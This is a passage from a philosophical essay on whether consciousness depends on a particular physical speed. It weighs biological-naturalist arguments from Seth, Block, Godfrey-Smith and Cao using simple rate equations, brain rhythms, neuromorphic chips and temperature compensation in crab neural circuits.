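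Reichert raises a broader objection. He grants that brains do many things that digital computers can only approximate, but asks why those things should matter to consciousness. The processes that matter may be a subset that computers can carry out. Or the details may determine exactly what a person sees, but not whether a machine could see in its own way. Seth has not ruled out these possibilities, and he says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

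In the scenario Seth calls weak, consciousness depends on features such as continuous fields and fine-grained timing, which some other material might conceivably share. In the strong scenario, it depends on what living matter is, including its metabolism. Seth says that his case is "drawn towards" the strong scenario, but he denies that life has to be based on carbon. Living things with a different chemistry would presumably metabolise at different rates, so he has no reason to insist on ours. Process dependence is the reading of speed that best fits the title of his 2026 reply to the commentators, *The Stuff Matters*.

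In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) hold a related view that consciousness depends on physical dynamics with a metabolic basis and not on computation, which they regard as an observer's description of a machine. They leave open whether an artificial system could have the right dynamics. An analog circuit would escape part of their criticism because its voltages change continuously, but it would still have to meet the metabolic requirement, and slowing it down would not help it do so.

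### Regulating the body

Seth connects this argument about life and time to experience through predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guesses when the signals do not fit. On this account, what a person consciously sees is the brain's current best guess.

The brain also makes guesses about the body, such as how fast the heart is beating or how much oxygen is in the blood. It uses these guesses mainly to keep the body within safe limits and only secondarily to find out facts about it. The brain can treat a prediction as a target and act to make it come true, for example by raising blood pressure as a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, while the sight of a cup mainly presents an object in a place. He also suggests that a formless feeling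 of simply being alive may underlie all other experience.

Regulation does depend on speed. In the simplest version of prediction-error correction, the brain moves its estimate $\mu$ towards the signal $x$ at a rate proportional to the error:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \kappa\,(x-\mu)$$

This is the production and decay equation again, with $\kappa x$ in place of $s$ and $\kappa$ in place of $k$. If $x$ is constant, the estimate $\mu$ ends up equal to it whatever the value of $\kappa$. If $x$ changes at a steady speed $v$, the estimate ends up trailing it by $v/\kappa$. For example, if blood pressure falls by 5 units per second and the brain's $\kappa$ is 2 per second, the estimate is 2.5 units out. In a brain ten times slower, it would be 25 units out, and the person might faint before the brain responded. If the body were also ten times slower, the error would be 2.5 units again.

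A brain therefore has to be fast enough to regulate its body. A brain a thousand times faster would track blood pressure to within 0.0025 units, so speeding up the brain alone would not impair this kind of regulation.

Seth goes further, using the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy here is a quantity that a system can calculate from its sensory signals, and it sets an upper limit on how surprising those signals are. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing it means reducing prediction errors. The principle describes anything that persists, from cells to whole animals, as acting to keep its free energy low. Seth suggests that the free energy involved in perception and the free energy that drives metabolism are in some physical sense the same thing. If so, the process behind conscious perception would extend down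 into the chemistry of the cell.

Even if that is right, the physics he cites does not single out a speed. One of his two results, Landauer's principle, says that erasing one bit of information costs at least

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The formula contains a temperature but no time. The other, the Jarzynski equality, relates the work done on a system to the change in its thermodynamic free energy, and it is famous among physicists precisely because it holds however fast or slowly the change happens.

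Several critics reject this part of Seth's case for reasons unrelated to speed. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes at length a reply by Matthias Michel, who objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people use their living bodies to digest food, fight infections and sleep dreamlessly. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask for evidence that Seth's chosen features are present only when consciousness is. These objections are strong against the idea that bodily regulation explains why some states are conscious and others are not. They are weaker against the claim that being alive is necessary for consciousness, since a necessary condition can be present when consciousness is absent, just as oxygen is necessary for fire but is also present in rooms that are not burning. However, we know that fires need oxygen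 because we have seen them go out without it, and Seth has no comparable case of a conscious system that lost its metabolism and kept everything else.

A biological naturalist also need not rely on predictive processing. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but calls his reliance on the framework "probably a wrong turn".

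### Spikes that protect the cell

Seth's most specific example of metabolism affecting what neurons do comes from the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels. Neurons often fire without being stimulated, and in a 2023 paper Chintaluri and Vogels proposed that some of these spikes protect the cell from damage caused by its own energy production.

A neuron's mitochondria, the structures that make most of its ATP, work best when the cell is using ATP. If a neuron is quiet for too long, ATP accumulates and slows the machinery that makes it. Electrons then leak from that machinery and combine with oxygen to form reactive oxygen species, chemicals that damage proteins, fats and DNA. A spike lets sodium into the cell, pumps use ATP to remove it, and ATP production can speed up again. Chintaluri and Vogels compare the spike to a release valve.

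They supported the idea with computer models, one of which reproduced changes in firing that other researchers had observed in fruit fly neurons that help control sleep. Seth writes that the paper shows that some spikes have this protective role, which is a little too strong. The paper showed that the hypothesis works in models and fits some existing data, and it listed experiments that could test the hypothesis.

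Suppose that the hypothesis is correct. Let $R$ be the level of reactive oxygen species, $p$ the rate at which an idle cell produces them, $c$ the fraction that the cell's other defences remove per second, $r$ the firing rate and $a$ the amount of production that each spike prevents. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = p - ar - cR$$

and the cell can stay below a dangerous level $R_{\max}$ only if

$$r \ge \frac{p - cR_{\max}}{a}$$

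If an idle cell produces 100 units of poison per second, its defences can remove 60 at the highest safe level, and each spike prevents 20, the cell has to fire at least twice a second. This minimum depends on $p$ and $c$, which are also rates. If the mitochondria and the defences both ran a thousand times faster, the minimum would be 2,000 spikes per second, and the cell would fire as many spikes for each unit of poison as before. But if a neuron fired at a thousandth of its normal rate while its mitochondria carried on as usual, poison would build up past the safe level.

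The example is therefore good evidence that firing and metabolism must stay coordinated in a living neuron, but not that either must run at a fixed speed. Chintaluri and Vogels were also not writing about experience. A circuit of transistors makes no reactive oxygen species, so its $p$ is zero and it can stay silent indefinitely. Engineers could add a voltage that rises during silence and triggers a spike, just as the AdEx model has a current that stands in for slow channels. The spikes would then come at the right moments but protect nothing. Seth could reasonably say that this circuit only imitates the metabolic role of the spikes, and the imitation would work equally well at any speed.

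A proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane, which Seth also discusses, has the same structure. Lane suggests that feeling began with the voltage across a bacterium's membrane. Metabolism maintains this voltage, so the voltage reflects how well the bacterium is doing in its surroundings. If the pumps supply a current $I$ and charge leaks back with conductance $g$, the voltage settles at $I/g$. Doubling both $I$ and $g$ therefore doesn't change the voltage that is supposed to carry the feeling.

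### Chemistry at the nanoscale

Godfrey-Smith's own case for the importance of metabolism, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), comes closer than any of these to a requirement in seconds. He stresses that the chemistry of life takes place in water, among objects a few nanometres across. At that size, parts move and change shape through the random collisions that drive gating and diffusion, rather than by pushing one another like the gears of a clock. Cells work by making some of these random events more likely than others. Godfrey-Smith uses this, among other points, to argue against the common view that the same mental states could easily occur in very different materials. In his view, a machine that matched the brain's large-scale organisation would still be a different kind of system inside.

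The sizes and temperatures involved do determine a speed. A sphere of radius $r$ takes a time $(2r)^2/2D$ to diffuse the length of its own diameter. Putting in the formula for $D$ from textbook physics gives

$$t \approx \frac{12\pi\eta r^3}{k_B T}$$

For a protein with a radius of 3 nanometres in water at body temperature, this is about 0.16 microseconds. The time grows with the cube of the radius, so an object a thousand times wider would take a billion times longer, or nearly three minutes. A machine with parts that large could not rely on random motion to bring them together quickly. The smallest features of modern transistors also measure nanometres, but they are fixed in place, so making parts smaller does not by itself reproduce the chemistry.

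If experience requires chemistry of this sort, it requires molecules that move their own width in about a tenth of a microsecond. The viscosity and temperature of liquid water set this pace, so this is a case of process dependence. But this pace does not determine the pace of thought. The same jostling water surrounds a channel that opens in a millisecond and a protein that lasts a week, and the range from 0.16 microseconds to a week spans a factor of more than a trillion. Where an event falls in that range depends on energy barriers as well as the jostling. Godfrey-Smith's argument gives a biological naturalist a reason to care about the random motion of molecules. Deriving the brain's actual tempo would also take an argument about the height of the barriers, which his argument does not depend on.

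### The cost in energy

In his 2022 paper *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that energy alone ties minds to their materials. His argument is roughly that any real system that processes information needs energy, and what the system is made of determines how much it needs and how it gets it. He concludes that information processing depends on materials, and that functionalists are wrong to think that minds do not. His evidence includes the brain's low energy use compared with the large power demands of artificial neural networks.

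The accelerated chips illustrate the difference. The BrainScaleS-2 prototype that learned to play Pong drew 57 milliwatts for 32 neurons. At a thousand times biological speed, it got through one second of biological time in a millisecond, at a cost of about 1.8 microjoules per neuron. A human brain spends about 0.23 nanojoules per neuron in a second, nearly 8,000 times less. (The comparison is a little unfair to the chip, since a few neurons had to share the overheads of the whole device.)

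Functionalists can accept all this, since their view allows that every mind needs some material and some source of energy. Cars also need energy, and the amount depends on the engine, but electric cars are still cars. Thagard can answer that he is concerned with the real world, where a mind that needs a power station may never get built and would never have evolved. That is a good reason to think such minds are unlikely to exist, but the conclusion about experience requires showing that a system that used that much energy would not be a mind.

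Energy does bear on speed, because hurrying is wasteful. Moving a charge $Q$ through a resistance $\rho$ in a time $\tau$ wastes an energy $Q^2\rho/\tau$, so doing it in half the time wastes twice as much. Going slowly has a cost too, since the system has to spend a power $M$ on upkeep for as long as the step lasts. Writing $B$ for $Q^2\rho$, the total for one step is

$$E = \frac{B}{\tau} + M\tau$$

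which is smallest when

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{B}{M}}$$

A system that has to save energy thus has a best pace, in seconds per step, determined by the constants of its material. If upkeep uses four times as much energy per second, the most efficient step takes half as long. Natural selection may have pushed brains towards such a pace, since an animal that wastes energy has to find more food. That would help to explain why neurons run at the speed they do, but a wasteful speed would make an animal go hungry sooner without in itself reducing its experience.

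## Do electrochemical signalling and brain-wide rhythms tie experience to a particular pace?

Every living cell has a metabolism, so Seth's critics ask whether yeast would be conscious too. A biological naturalist who wants to exclude yeast can point to activities found only in nervous systems. Neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and large populations of neurons produce rhythms that spread across a brain. A signal takes roughly a millisecond to cross a synapse, and many brain rhythms repeat between one and a hundred times a second. These activities seem better candidates for tying experience to a pace than the weekly replacement of proteins.

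### Roles and realisers

Ned Block distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, which is the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, glass and cast iron are both fragile, meaning that they break when struck, but glass breaks because its molecules are disordered and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, uses this distinction to sort theories of consciousness. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while physicalists, in his sense, identify it with the role's realiser. Global workspace theory, on which a conscious perception is one that the brain broadcasts to all its cognitive systems, is functionalist. *Theories of Consciousness* points out that nothing in that theory requires electrochemical signals, so silicon could do the broadcasting just as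 well.

Block's 2025 article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* defends the possibility that consciousness needs a particular realiser. Speed could then matter, because descriptions of roles usually omit durations, which makes speed a fact about the realiser. Block thinks functionalists have neglected such facts.

Block points instead to electrochemical signalling. When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, it opens calcium channels, and the calcium makes small packets of transmitter empty into the gap between cells. The transmitter opens channels in the next cell, which turns the signal back into a voltage. According to Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Block tweeted in 2022 that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly in this way, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant.

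The same argument would support other shared features equally well, since the systems we are sure are conscious also run at roughly the same pace, contain a lot of water and descend from fish. Block needs another reason to pick out electrochemical signalling, and he looks for one in evolution. Comb jellies may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree. At one stage of life they have a nerve net that is almost entirely electrical, with chemical synapses only where it meets sense organs and muscles. In a January 2026 conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block says this design was an evolutionary dead end, whereas electrochemical nervous systems led to much more complex animals. He calls his proposal speculation and says the evidence about early animals is in flux.

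Electrical connections pass signals on almost without delay. Chemical synapses are slower, but they are the design that led to animals like us. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, offers an explanation in which the slowness itself is not useful. A purely electrical system might be very fast, but it would be hard to rewire through experience, whereas chemical synapses are easy to modify. On this account, animals tolerate the delay because chemical synapses let them learn. Chemical synapses also help neurons inhibit one another, but *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a summary of Block's article, notes that he admits some electrical synapses do this too.

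How fast signals must alternate between physical forms depends on how broadly Block defines that alternation. The BrainScaleS-2 chip converts a neuron's analog voltage into a digital message, then converts the message into a current in the next neuron. If consciousness needs signals that switch between any two physical forms, the chip already meets that condition at a thousand times the brain's pace, but if one form has to be chemical, it fails at any pace. Block's remarks to Carroll make the chemical requirement harder to defend, since he says that mechanisms matter and materials do not, and that neurons might work with different ions or even some kind of silicon. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* argues that anyone who accepts some changes of material has to explain why others would remove consciousness. Block has no explanation yet, and says he would give even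 odds on whether consciousness depends on computation or on something beneath it.

Two of Block's comments mention time. He agrees with Carroll that conscious experience is "intrinsically temporal". Like Seth's argument about time, this counts against order dependence but doesn't tie experience to a particular pace. In an older exchange that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block also says that some of the ways neurons affect one another, such as the slow spread of transmitter through the surrounding fluid, may be impossible to simulate "in real time in a small space". That is an engineering obstacle to building a replacement neuron, and he sets it aside for the sake of argument. His proposal therefore requires only process dependence.

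### A gas that ignores the wiring

Pelczar contrasts Block, who thinks biology might contribute something to consciousness beyond any function, with the philosopher Rosa Cao, who thinks biology matters because it performs functions that nothing else can. Cao's is a Type B view in the terms introduced earlier.

One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons make when they are active. Most transmitters stay outside the cells they act on, but nitric oxide passes straight through membranes. It can therefore affect any cell nearby, whether or not a synapse connects the two. How far it gets depends on how fast it diffuses and how fast the tissue destroys it. If a cell releases the gas steadily, its concentration falls off over a characteristic distance

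$$L = \sqrt{\frac{D}{k}}$$

where $D$ is the diffusion coefficient and $k$ is the fraction destroyed per unit of time. Nitric oxide has a $D$ of about 3.3 µm²/ms in water. Estimates of its lifetime in the brain vary widely, but if half of it disappears every 100 milliseconds, $L$ is about 22 micrometres. A sphere of that radius in the cortex contains tens of thousands of synapses.

If the gas broke down a thousand times faster but diffused at the same speed, $L$ would shrink to 0.7 micrometres, and the gas would reach one or two synapses. If diffusion also sped up a thousandfold, $L$ would return to 22 micrometres. So the function that interests Cao depends on the ratio between the rates of diffusion and breakdown.

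Electronics can imitate the way nitric oxide spreads. Charge moving through a leaky grid of resistors obeys the same equation as a diffusing gas, and in the 1980s Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built such a grid into an artificial retina. But nitric oxide also widens blood vessels, changes how much transmitter cells release and alters some of their ion channels. Cases like this support the general claim in Cao (2022), *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, that complex, integrated functions place more constraints on what could realise them than single-purpose functions do. A mousetrap only has to catch mice, so it can be made of almost anything, but it is much harder to find a substitute for something that does four jobs at once when each job affects the others.

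If Cao's argument is right, an accelerated circuit would have to match the whole web of interactions, including their relative timing. If a circuit did this at a thousand times the brain's speed, her argument would give no reason to slow it down, though she doubts that other materials can match these interactions at any speed. Whether the functions must also keep pace with a body is a question of environment dependence.

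### How similar is similar enough?

Philosophers often imagine a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in another material. Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea does not make sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. His simplest example is timing. If some process in the duplicate takes a millisecond longer, or two parallel processes fall slightly out of step, the duplicate is doing something slightly different. He says the question of how exact the timing must be in a "perfect" duplicate is ill-posed. He credits Cao with changing his mind about these issues in about 2006, when Godfrey-Smith was teaching at Harvard.

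The philosopher David Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so a neuron that receives the same input twice will not respond at exactly the same moment. He argues that a duplicate does as well as the neuron itself if it responds within the neuron's normal range of variation. Godfrey-Smith replies that the noise is part of how living systems work, and that neurons also change with use, so small differences build up over time.

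Neither of them discusses a copy that runs a thousand times too fast, and it is hard to say how similar such a copy is to the original. Suppose that three neurons in a brain fire at 0, 10 and 30 milliseconds. In a fast copy they fire at 0, 0.01 and 0.03 milliseconds. In an imprecise copy that runs at normal speed, they fire at 0, 14 and 26. Measured in milliseconds, the imprecise copy is much closer to the original, since no neuron is off by more than 4 milliseconds. Measured by proportions, the fast copy matches the original exactly, because its second interval is still twice as long as its first. In the imprecise copy, the second interval is shorter than the first. Someone who thinks similarity of timing matters has to choose between these measures, and ratio dependence and absolute-rate dependence imply opposite choices.

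Godfrey-Smith says that if a process underlying an experience goes on for another millisecond, the experience differs too. This shows that speed affects how long experiences last, but it doesn't follow that speed affects what they are like or whether they happen. A headache that lasts 30 seconds would be over in 30 milliseconds if the brain ran a thousand times faster. Anyone timing it would record the difference, but it may not feel any shorter to the person who has it. In the half-speed room, a headache that lasts an hour by the kitchen clock lasts two hours by the hidden one, and the occupant notices only the hour.

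### Brain rhythms

Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination of two kinds of brain activity is central to the biology of feeling. In one, neurons fire and affect particular other neurons through synapses. In the other, which is slower and more diffuse, ions move rhythmically back and forth across the membranes of many cells, mostly in amounts too small to set off an impulse. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the resulting waves. The two kinds of activity affect each other.

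Brain waves change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, but this alone is weak evidence that they contribute to experience. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, describes a sceptical view on which the waves are like the hum of an old computer, which changes when the machine works harder but contributes nothing to the work. On a less dismissive view, rhythms keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to what anyone thinks or feels. The best-known claim for a larger role, that fast "gamma" waves bind colours and shapes into a single visual scene, remains very controversial. Godfrey-Smith gives more weight to a study in which people did better on memory tasks after researchers used a device on the scalp to bring a slow rhythm into closer synchrony.

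He also relies on fruit fly experiments from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. In 2003 van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved an object through a fly's field of view and recorded two responses in its brain, a rhythm of 20–30 cycles per second (Hz) and a slower wave. Reward changed the fast rhythm but not the slow wave. The fast rhythm also depended on the object's shape but not on its contrast with the background, while the slow wave depended on contrast but not on shape. When the fly entered a sleep-like state, the fast rhythm became much weaker but the slow wave did not. These results suggest that the fast rhythm is related to paying attention to objects.

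In a 2020 experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. When a fly attends to a flickering object, the flicker rate appears in its brain activity, so the researchers could track which object it was attending to. Flies normally prefer large objects, and their brain activity matched the large object's flicker more closely. The researchers then used light to activate genetically modified neurons in the flies' reward circuit, which taught the flies to associate the small object with reward. Afterwards, the flies attended to the small object more often, and their own 20–30 Hz rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

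The flicker was slower than the rhythm, so "in step" means that the waves peak at the same points in every flicker. If an object flickers 6 times a second and the rhythm has 24 waves a second, for example, four waves fit into each flicker. This relation between the two rates would still hold if both ran a thousand times faster.

Godfrey-Smith acknowledges a limit to the fly evidence. The researchers changed what the flies found rewarding and saw the rhythm change in response. It would have been more convincing to change the rhythm and see a change in attention. The evidence is also about attention, and a sceptic can doubt that a fly's attention involves any experience.

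### Why 25 waves a second?

The fly's rhythm overlaps with the human "beta" band, which runs from about 13 to 30 Hz, although a human brain has some 400,000 times as many neurons. In 2013 György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer described a similar pattern among mammals, whose main brain rhythms stay at nearly the same frequencies even though brain volume varies several-thousandfold. This is probably the best evidence that brains have a particular pace, measured in seconds.

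A defender of absolute-rate dependence could say that evolution has kept the frequencies because experience needs them. But coordination would give it the same reason to keep them. Suppose that a rhythm of frequency $f$ has to synchronise two areas, and that a signal takes a time $d$ to travel between them. The second area then lags behind the first by

$$\varphi = 360^\circ \times f d$$

If signals take 10 milliseconds to travel between two brain areas, a 25 Hz rhythm in one lags the other by 90°, a quarter of a cycle. If only the rhythm sped up, to 50 Hz, the lag would be 180°, and one area would be most active when the other was least active. A brain with fixed delays therefore cannot change its rhythms freely. If the delays shrank in proportion to the cycles, the lag would stay at 90° at any speed. Animals of all sizes also have to deal with objects that move and fall at similar speeds,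 which gives them a second reason to keep similar rhythms.

On BrainScaleS-2, a 25 Hz rhythm would run at 25,000 Hz. The delay of about a microsecond between chips would cause a phase lag of only 9°, so the pace itself would not prevent the chips from synchronising. At an acceleration factor of 10,000, the lag would be 90°.

Godfrey-Smith could object to the chip on other grounds. He says that a computer can model rhythms without having them, and that an artificial system would need hardware in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affect the rhythms, with something like a cell membrane in each node. The chip passes part of this test, because its voltages actually rise and fall. But its neurons are designed to influence one another only by sending spikes. Faint swings in one neuron's voltage don't affect its neighbours, apart from some interference that the engineers try to minimise. The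 chip therefore lacks the diffuse kind of activity, and slowing it down would not add it.

He also takes biological naturalism to claim that what a system does depends on its physical make-up, not that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and yet differ in consciousness because of what they are made of. He could thus accept a fast system made of something else if its activity was similar enough, and his argument from everyday experience suggests which similarities he would look for. A person may be attending to one thing while mood, tiredness, background noise and the feel of the body all affect the whole experience. A brain whose large-scale rhythms respond to many influences at once would naturally produce experience of this type. The description involves several timescales, since a mood outlasts a noise by hours, but it only requires that the mood be slow compared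 with the noise.

### Flickering lights

Block has objected to Godfrey-Smith's proposal by pointing to modern electric lights, which flicker at various frequencies and might be expected to disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered so much to consciousness, Block says, we would notice the disturbance. Godfrey-Smith's published response is "Good question."

Part of the answer may be that most of this flicker is too fast to have much effect. Older mains-powered lamps flicker 100 or 120 times a second, and the visual system passes on such fast changes only weakly. Slower flicker has obvious effects. Many people who close their eyes in front of a light flashing about 10 times a second see moving patterns and colours that are not there. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with red and blue flashes at about 12 Hz sent more than 600 Japanese viewers to hospital, many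 with seizures.

These cases weaken Block's objection but do little to support the proposal. A flashing light also makes neurons in the visual system fire, and that firing might cause the hallucinations even if diffuse rhythms play no part. The relevant frequencies also depend on the speed of the viewer's brain. If everything in the brain ran a thousand times faster, a light would presumably have to flash 10,000 times a second to produce the same patterns.

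### Electromagnetic fields

Some researchers identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field, which moving ions help create. If they are right, whether a fast circuit could have experience would depend on whether the important feature of the field is its strength, frequency or pattern.

If experience needed only a strong electric field, chips would be better candidates for it than brains. Fields in the cortex reach a few volts per metre, while two wires on a chip that are a tenth of a micrometre apart and differ by one volt have a field of ten million volts per metre between them.

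Johnjoe McFadden, who has defended a field theory since 2000, requires the field to influence the firing of neurons, so that the conscious field can affect what the person does. This brings in frequency, because a membrane takes time to charge. A membrane with time constant $\tau$ passes on a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}}$$

of a field's effect on its voltage, compared with a steady field. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the fraction is about a half at 25 Hz and less than a thousandth at 25,000 Hz. Ordinary neurons would hardly notice a field that ran a thousand times too fast. Neurons with a time constant of 10 microseconds would respond to it as ours respond to 25 Hz, because only the product $f\tau$ appears in the formula. The philosopher Andy Clark uses the same physics for a different purpose in a passage quoted by Hanna, in *Minding the Body*. If experience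 requires fast processing, and the rest of the body filters out fast signals before they reach the brain, then the body can influence experience but cannot be part of its machinery. "Fast" here means fast compared with the body.

In 2000 Susan Pockett proposed that conscious experiences are identical with certain patterns in space and time in the electromagnetic field. On this view, a field with the right pattern would be conscious whatever produced it. Suppose a device reproduced the pattern of someone tasting coffee, but a thousand times faster. If this still counts as the same pattern, speed is irrelevant in Pockett's theory. If it counts as a different pattern, the number of cycles per second alone makes the difference to experience, which is absolute-rate dependence. The physics of fields gives no reason to prefer the second answer. Electromagnetic waves are kilometres long at both 25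 Hz and 25,000 Hz, so at either frequency the shape of the field inside a skull depends almost entirely on where the charges and currents are.

### Computation that mixes its levels

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru defend biological computationalism, a position between Block's and the functionalists'. They argue that brains compute, but not in the way digital computers do. Brain computation is hybrid, because continuous changes and discrete events influence each other. It is also scale-inseparable, their term for the dense coupling between levels that *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes. Energy limits shape all of this computation, and Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* describes the mixing of scales as a strategy for saving energy.

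A system can be hybrid at any speed. The accelerated chip's AdEx neurons combine continuous physical voltages with sudden spikes, so they are a clear example of hybrid computation.

Scale-inseparability involves speed more directly. Take a fast process $x$ and a slow process $y$ that affect each other:

$$\tau_f\,\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x,y), \qquad \tau_s\,\frac{dy}{dt} = G(x,y)$$

If the ratio $\varepsilon = \tau_f/\tau_s$ is tiny, $x$ usually settles before $y$ changes much, so a modeller can replace $x$ with its settled value and model the two levels separately. A neuron's voltage changes in about 10 milliseconds and its proteins in about a week, so $\varepsilon$ is around $10^{-8}$, and someone modelling a single thought can treat the proteins as fixed. But the potassium channel Kv1.1 takes up to 4.7 milliseconds to open, about half the membrane's time constant, so neither the channel nor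 the voltage settles first and the modeller has to follow both. Multiplying every rate by a thousand leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged.

Digital computers have cleanly separated levels because engineers make $\varepsilon$ small. They set the clock slow enough for the transistors to settle before each tick, so programmers can ignore voltages. Hobbyists sometimes "overclock" a computer by speeding up the clock alone, and if they go too far, voltages that haven't settled corrupt the program's results. The levels then begin to mix, but nobody would expect this to make the computer conscious. So mixing levels is not sufficient for consciousness, and Milinkovic and Aru need to appeal to the particular way the brain mixes them.

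*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* reports that Milinkovic and Aru connect these features to consciousness through the unity of experience, its variety, its coherence over time and its sensitivity to context. It objects that they have not shown why the features should be essential to consciousness, when they might just be how biology happens to produce it. Even if the features are essential, none of them sets a speed. Ratio dependence is enough for Milinkovic and Aru's argument, and the energy supply limits how fast a particular material can go.

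### Feeling as the flow of ions

The proposal that ties feeling most directly to ion channels came in 2014 from Norman Cook, Gil Carvalho and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. When channels open during an impulse, ions rush in and briefly expose the cell's interior to the outside world. The three researchers took this exposure to be the cellular root of sentience. A letter in Scientific American's *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch* applies the idea on a larger scale, describing animal awareness as a consequence of "the coordinated 'irritability' of billions of excitable cells".

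The heart is a difficult case for the letter's version. It contains a few billion excitable muscle cells that fire in close coordination about once a second, yet hardly anyone thinks hearts are conscious. A defender could say that brain cells are coordinated in a richer way, but then much of the explanation would depend on how the cells are organised.

An impulse disturbs a thin fibre more than a large cell body, because the fibre has more membrane for its volume. To change the voltage by 100 millivolts, about 6,000 sodium ions must enter through each square micrometre of membrane. In a round cell body 20 micrometres wide, this adds about 0.03% to a typical amount of sodium inside. In a fibre 0.2 micrometres wide, it adds about 2%, nearly 70 times as much. The larger effect in thin fibres fits with another of Damasio's ideas. *Feelings program*, USC Dornsife's description of his group's research,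 gives unmyelinated fibres a critical role in feeling. These fibres are thin and lack the fatty sheath that insulates faster ones. The description also emphasises signals that bypass synapses.

Unmyelinated fibres carry impulses at around a metre per second, compared with about a hundred for the fastest fibres. Someone who stubs a toe often feels a sharp pain almost immediately and a dull ache a second or so later, when the slower signals arrive. This delay does not show that a feeling such as the ache depends on slow fibres. Rather than the fibres' speed, Damasio's group is interested in how exposed they are to their chemical surroundings.

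If feeling consists in this flow of ions, gating speed matters because it affects how many ions enter each time a channel opens. A channel that stays open for a millisecond lets in about 10,000 ions, enough to charge more than a square micrometre of membrane. If channels opened and shut a thousand times faster while ions still passed through them at the old rate, each opening would admit about ten ions. The cell would then need some 600 openings to charge each square micrometre. A few short stretches of nerve fibre have more than a thousand sodium channels per square micrometre, so such a membrane is possible, though its ion pumps would have to keep up.

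A view that ties feeling to this flow is again one of process dependence. Transistors have no interior chemistry for an impulse to disturb, so Cook, Carvalho and Damasio could deny that an accelerated circuit feels, but they would have to deny it equally of a circuit running at the speed of a brain.

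## What happens when living nervous systems run faster or slower?

None of the views examined so far requires experience to run at a fixed absolute speed, but living nervous systems might still need to. A crab's neurons warm and cool with the sea, some fish heat their own eyes, and a fever slightly speeds up the brain. The ion channels, transmitters and pumps stay in place while their speeds change, so these cases come closer than any electronic circuit to testing the effect of speed alone.

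### A rhythm in a crab's stomach

The Jonah crab filters food with stomach muscles that contract about once a second. A cluster of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls them. In its pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence. The ganglion continues to produce this rhythm in a dish, where researchers can control its temperature.

Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed seven of these preparations from 7 to 23 °C. A crab in shallow water can meet nearly the same range in one summer day. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, a Q10 of about 2.3. For each group of neurons, the researchers also worked out the phase

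$$\varphi_i = \frac{d_i}{T}$$

where $T$ is the length of a cycle and $d_i$ the delay from the start of the cycle to the moment when the group starts or stops firing. The phases did not change detectably. A neuron that fires 40% of the way through the cycle, for example, would fire after 0.57 seconds in the cold ganglion and 0.14 seconds in the warm one.

Processes inside the cells speed up by different factors, even though from the outside every delay seems to shrink by the same factor, as if the physics had been rescaled. Tang and colleagues found a Q10 of 3.8 for the rate at which one potassium current shuts off, but only 1.6 for the membrane's conductance. Over 16 degrees, the first increases about eightfold and the second doubles. The phases stay constant because currents with opposite effects speed up together. One current makes a neuron fire sooner after its neighbours have silenced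 it, another delays it, and warming makes both stronger and faster.

The ratios between the neurons' firing times therefore stayed the same when their pace changed fourfold, while some of the ratios between the underlying processes changed by a factor of four. Anyone who requires fixed ratios at the level of channels has to count the ganglion as a different system when its pace changes between morning and afternoon.

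This stability is hard to achieve. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,270 neurons that differed only in their maximum conductances, with a Q10 of 2 for every gate. All of them fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C. When the researchers varied the temperature, 39.5% of the neurons either stopped bursting somewhere in the range or slowed down at some point as they got warmer. Giving every gate the same Q10 was not enough, because warming the gates does not make the membrane charge any faster. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a later model of the whole circuit, which needed 31 conductances and 24 Q10 values. It reports that a working set was virtually impossible to find at random and required a systematic search, a role that evolution presumably played in the crab.

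Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) replicated the main result in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature*. The phases stayed constant between 11 and 21 °C, though the frequency had a somewhat lower Q10 of about 1.75. When they blocked one of the balancing currents, the phases shifted. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that the rhythm also keeps its phases in intact crabs, within a permissive temperature range.

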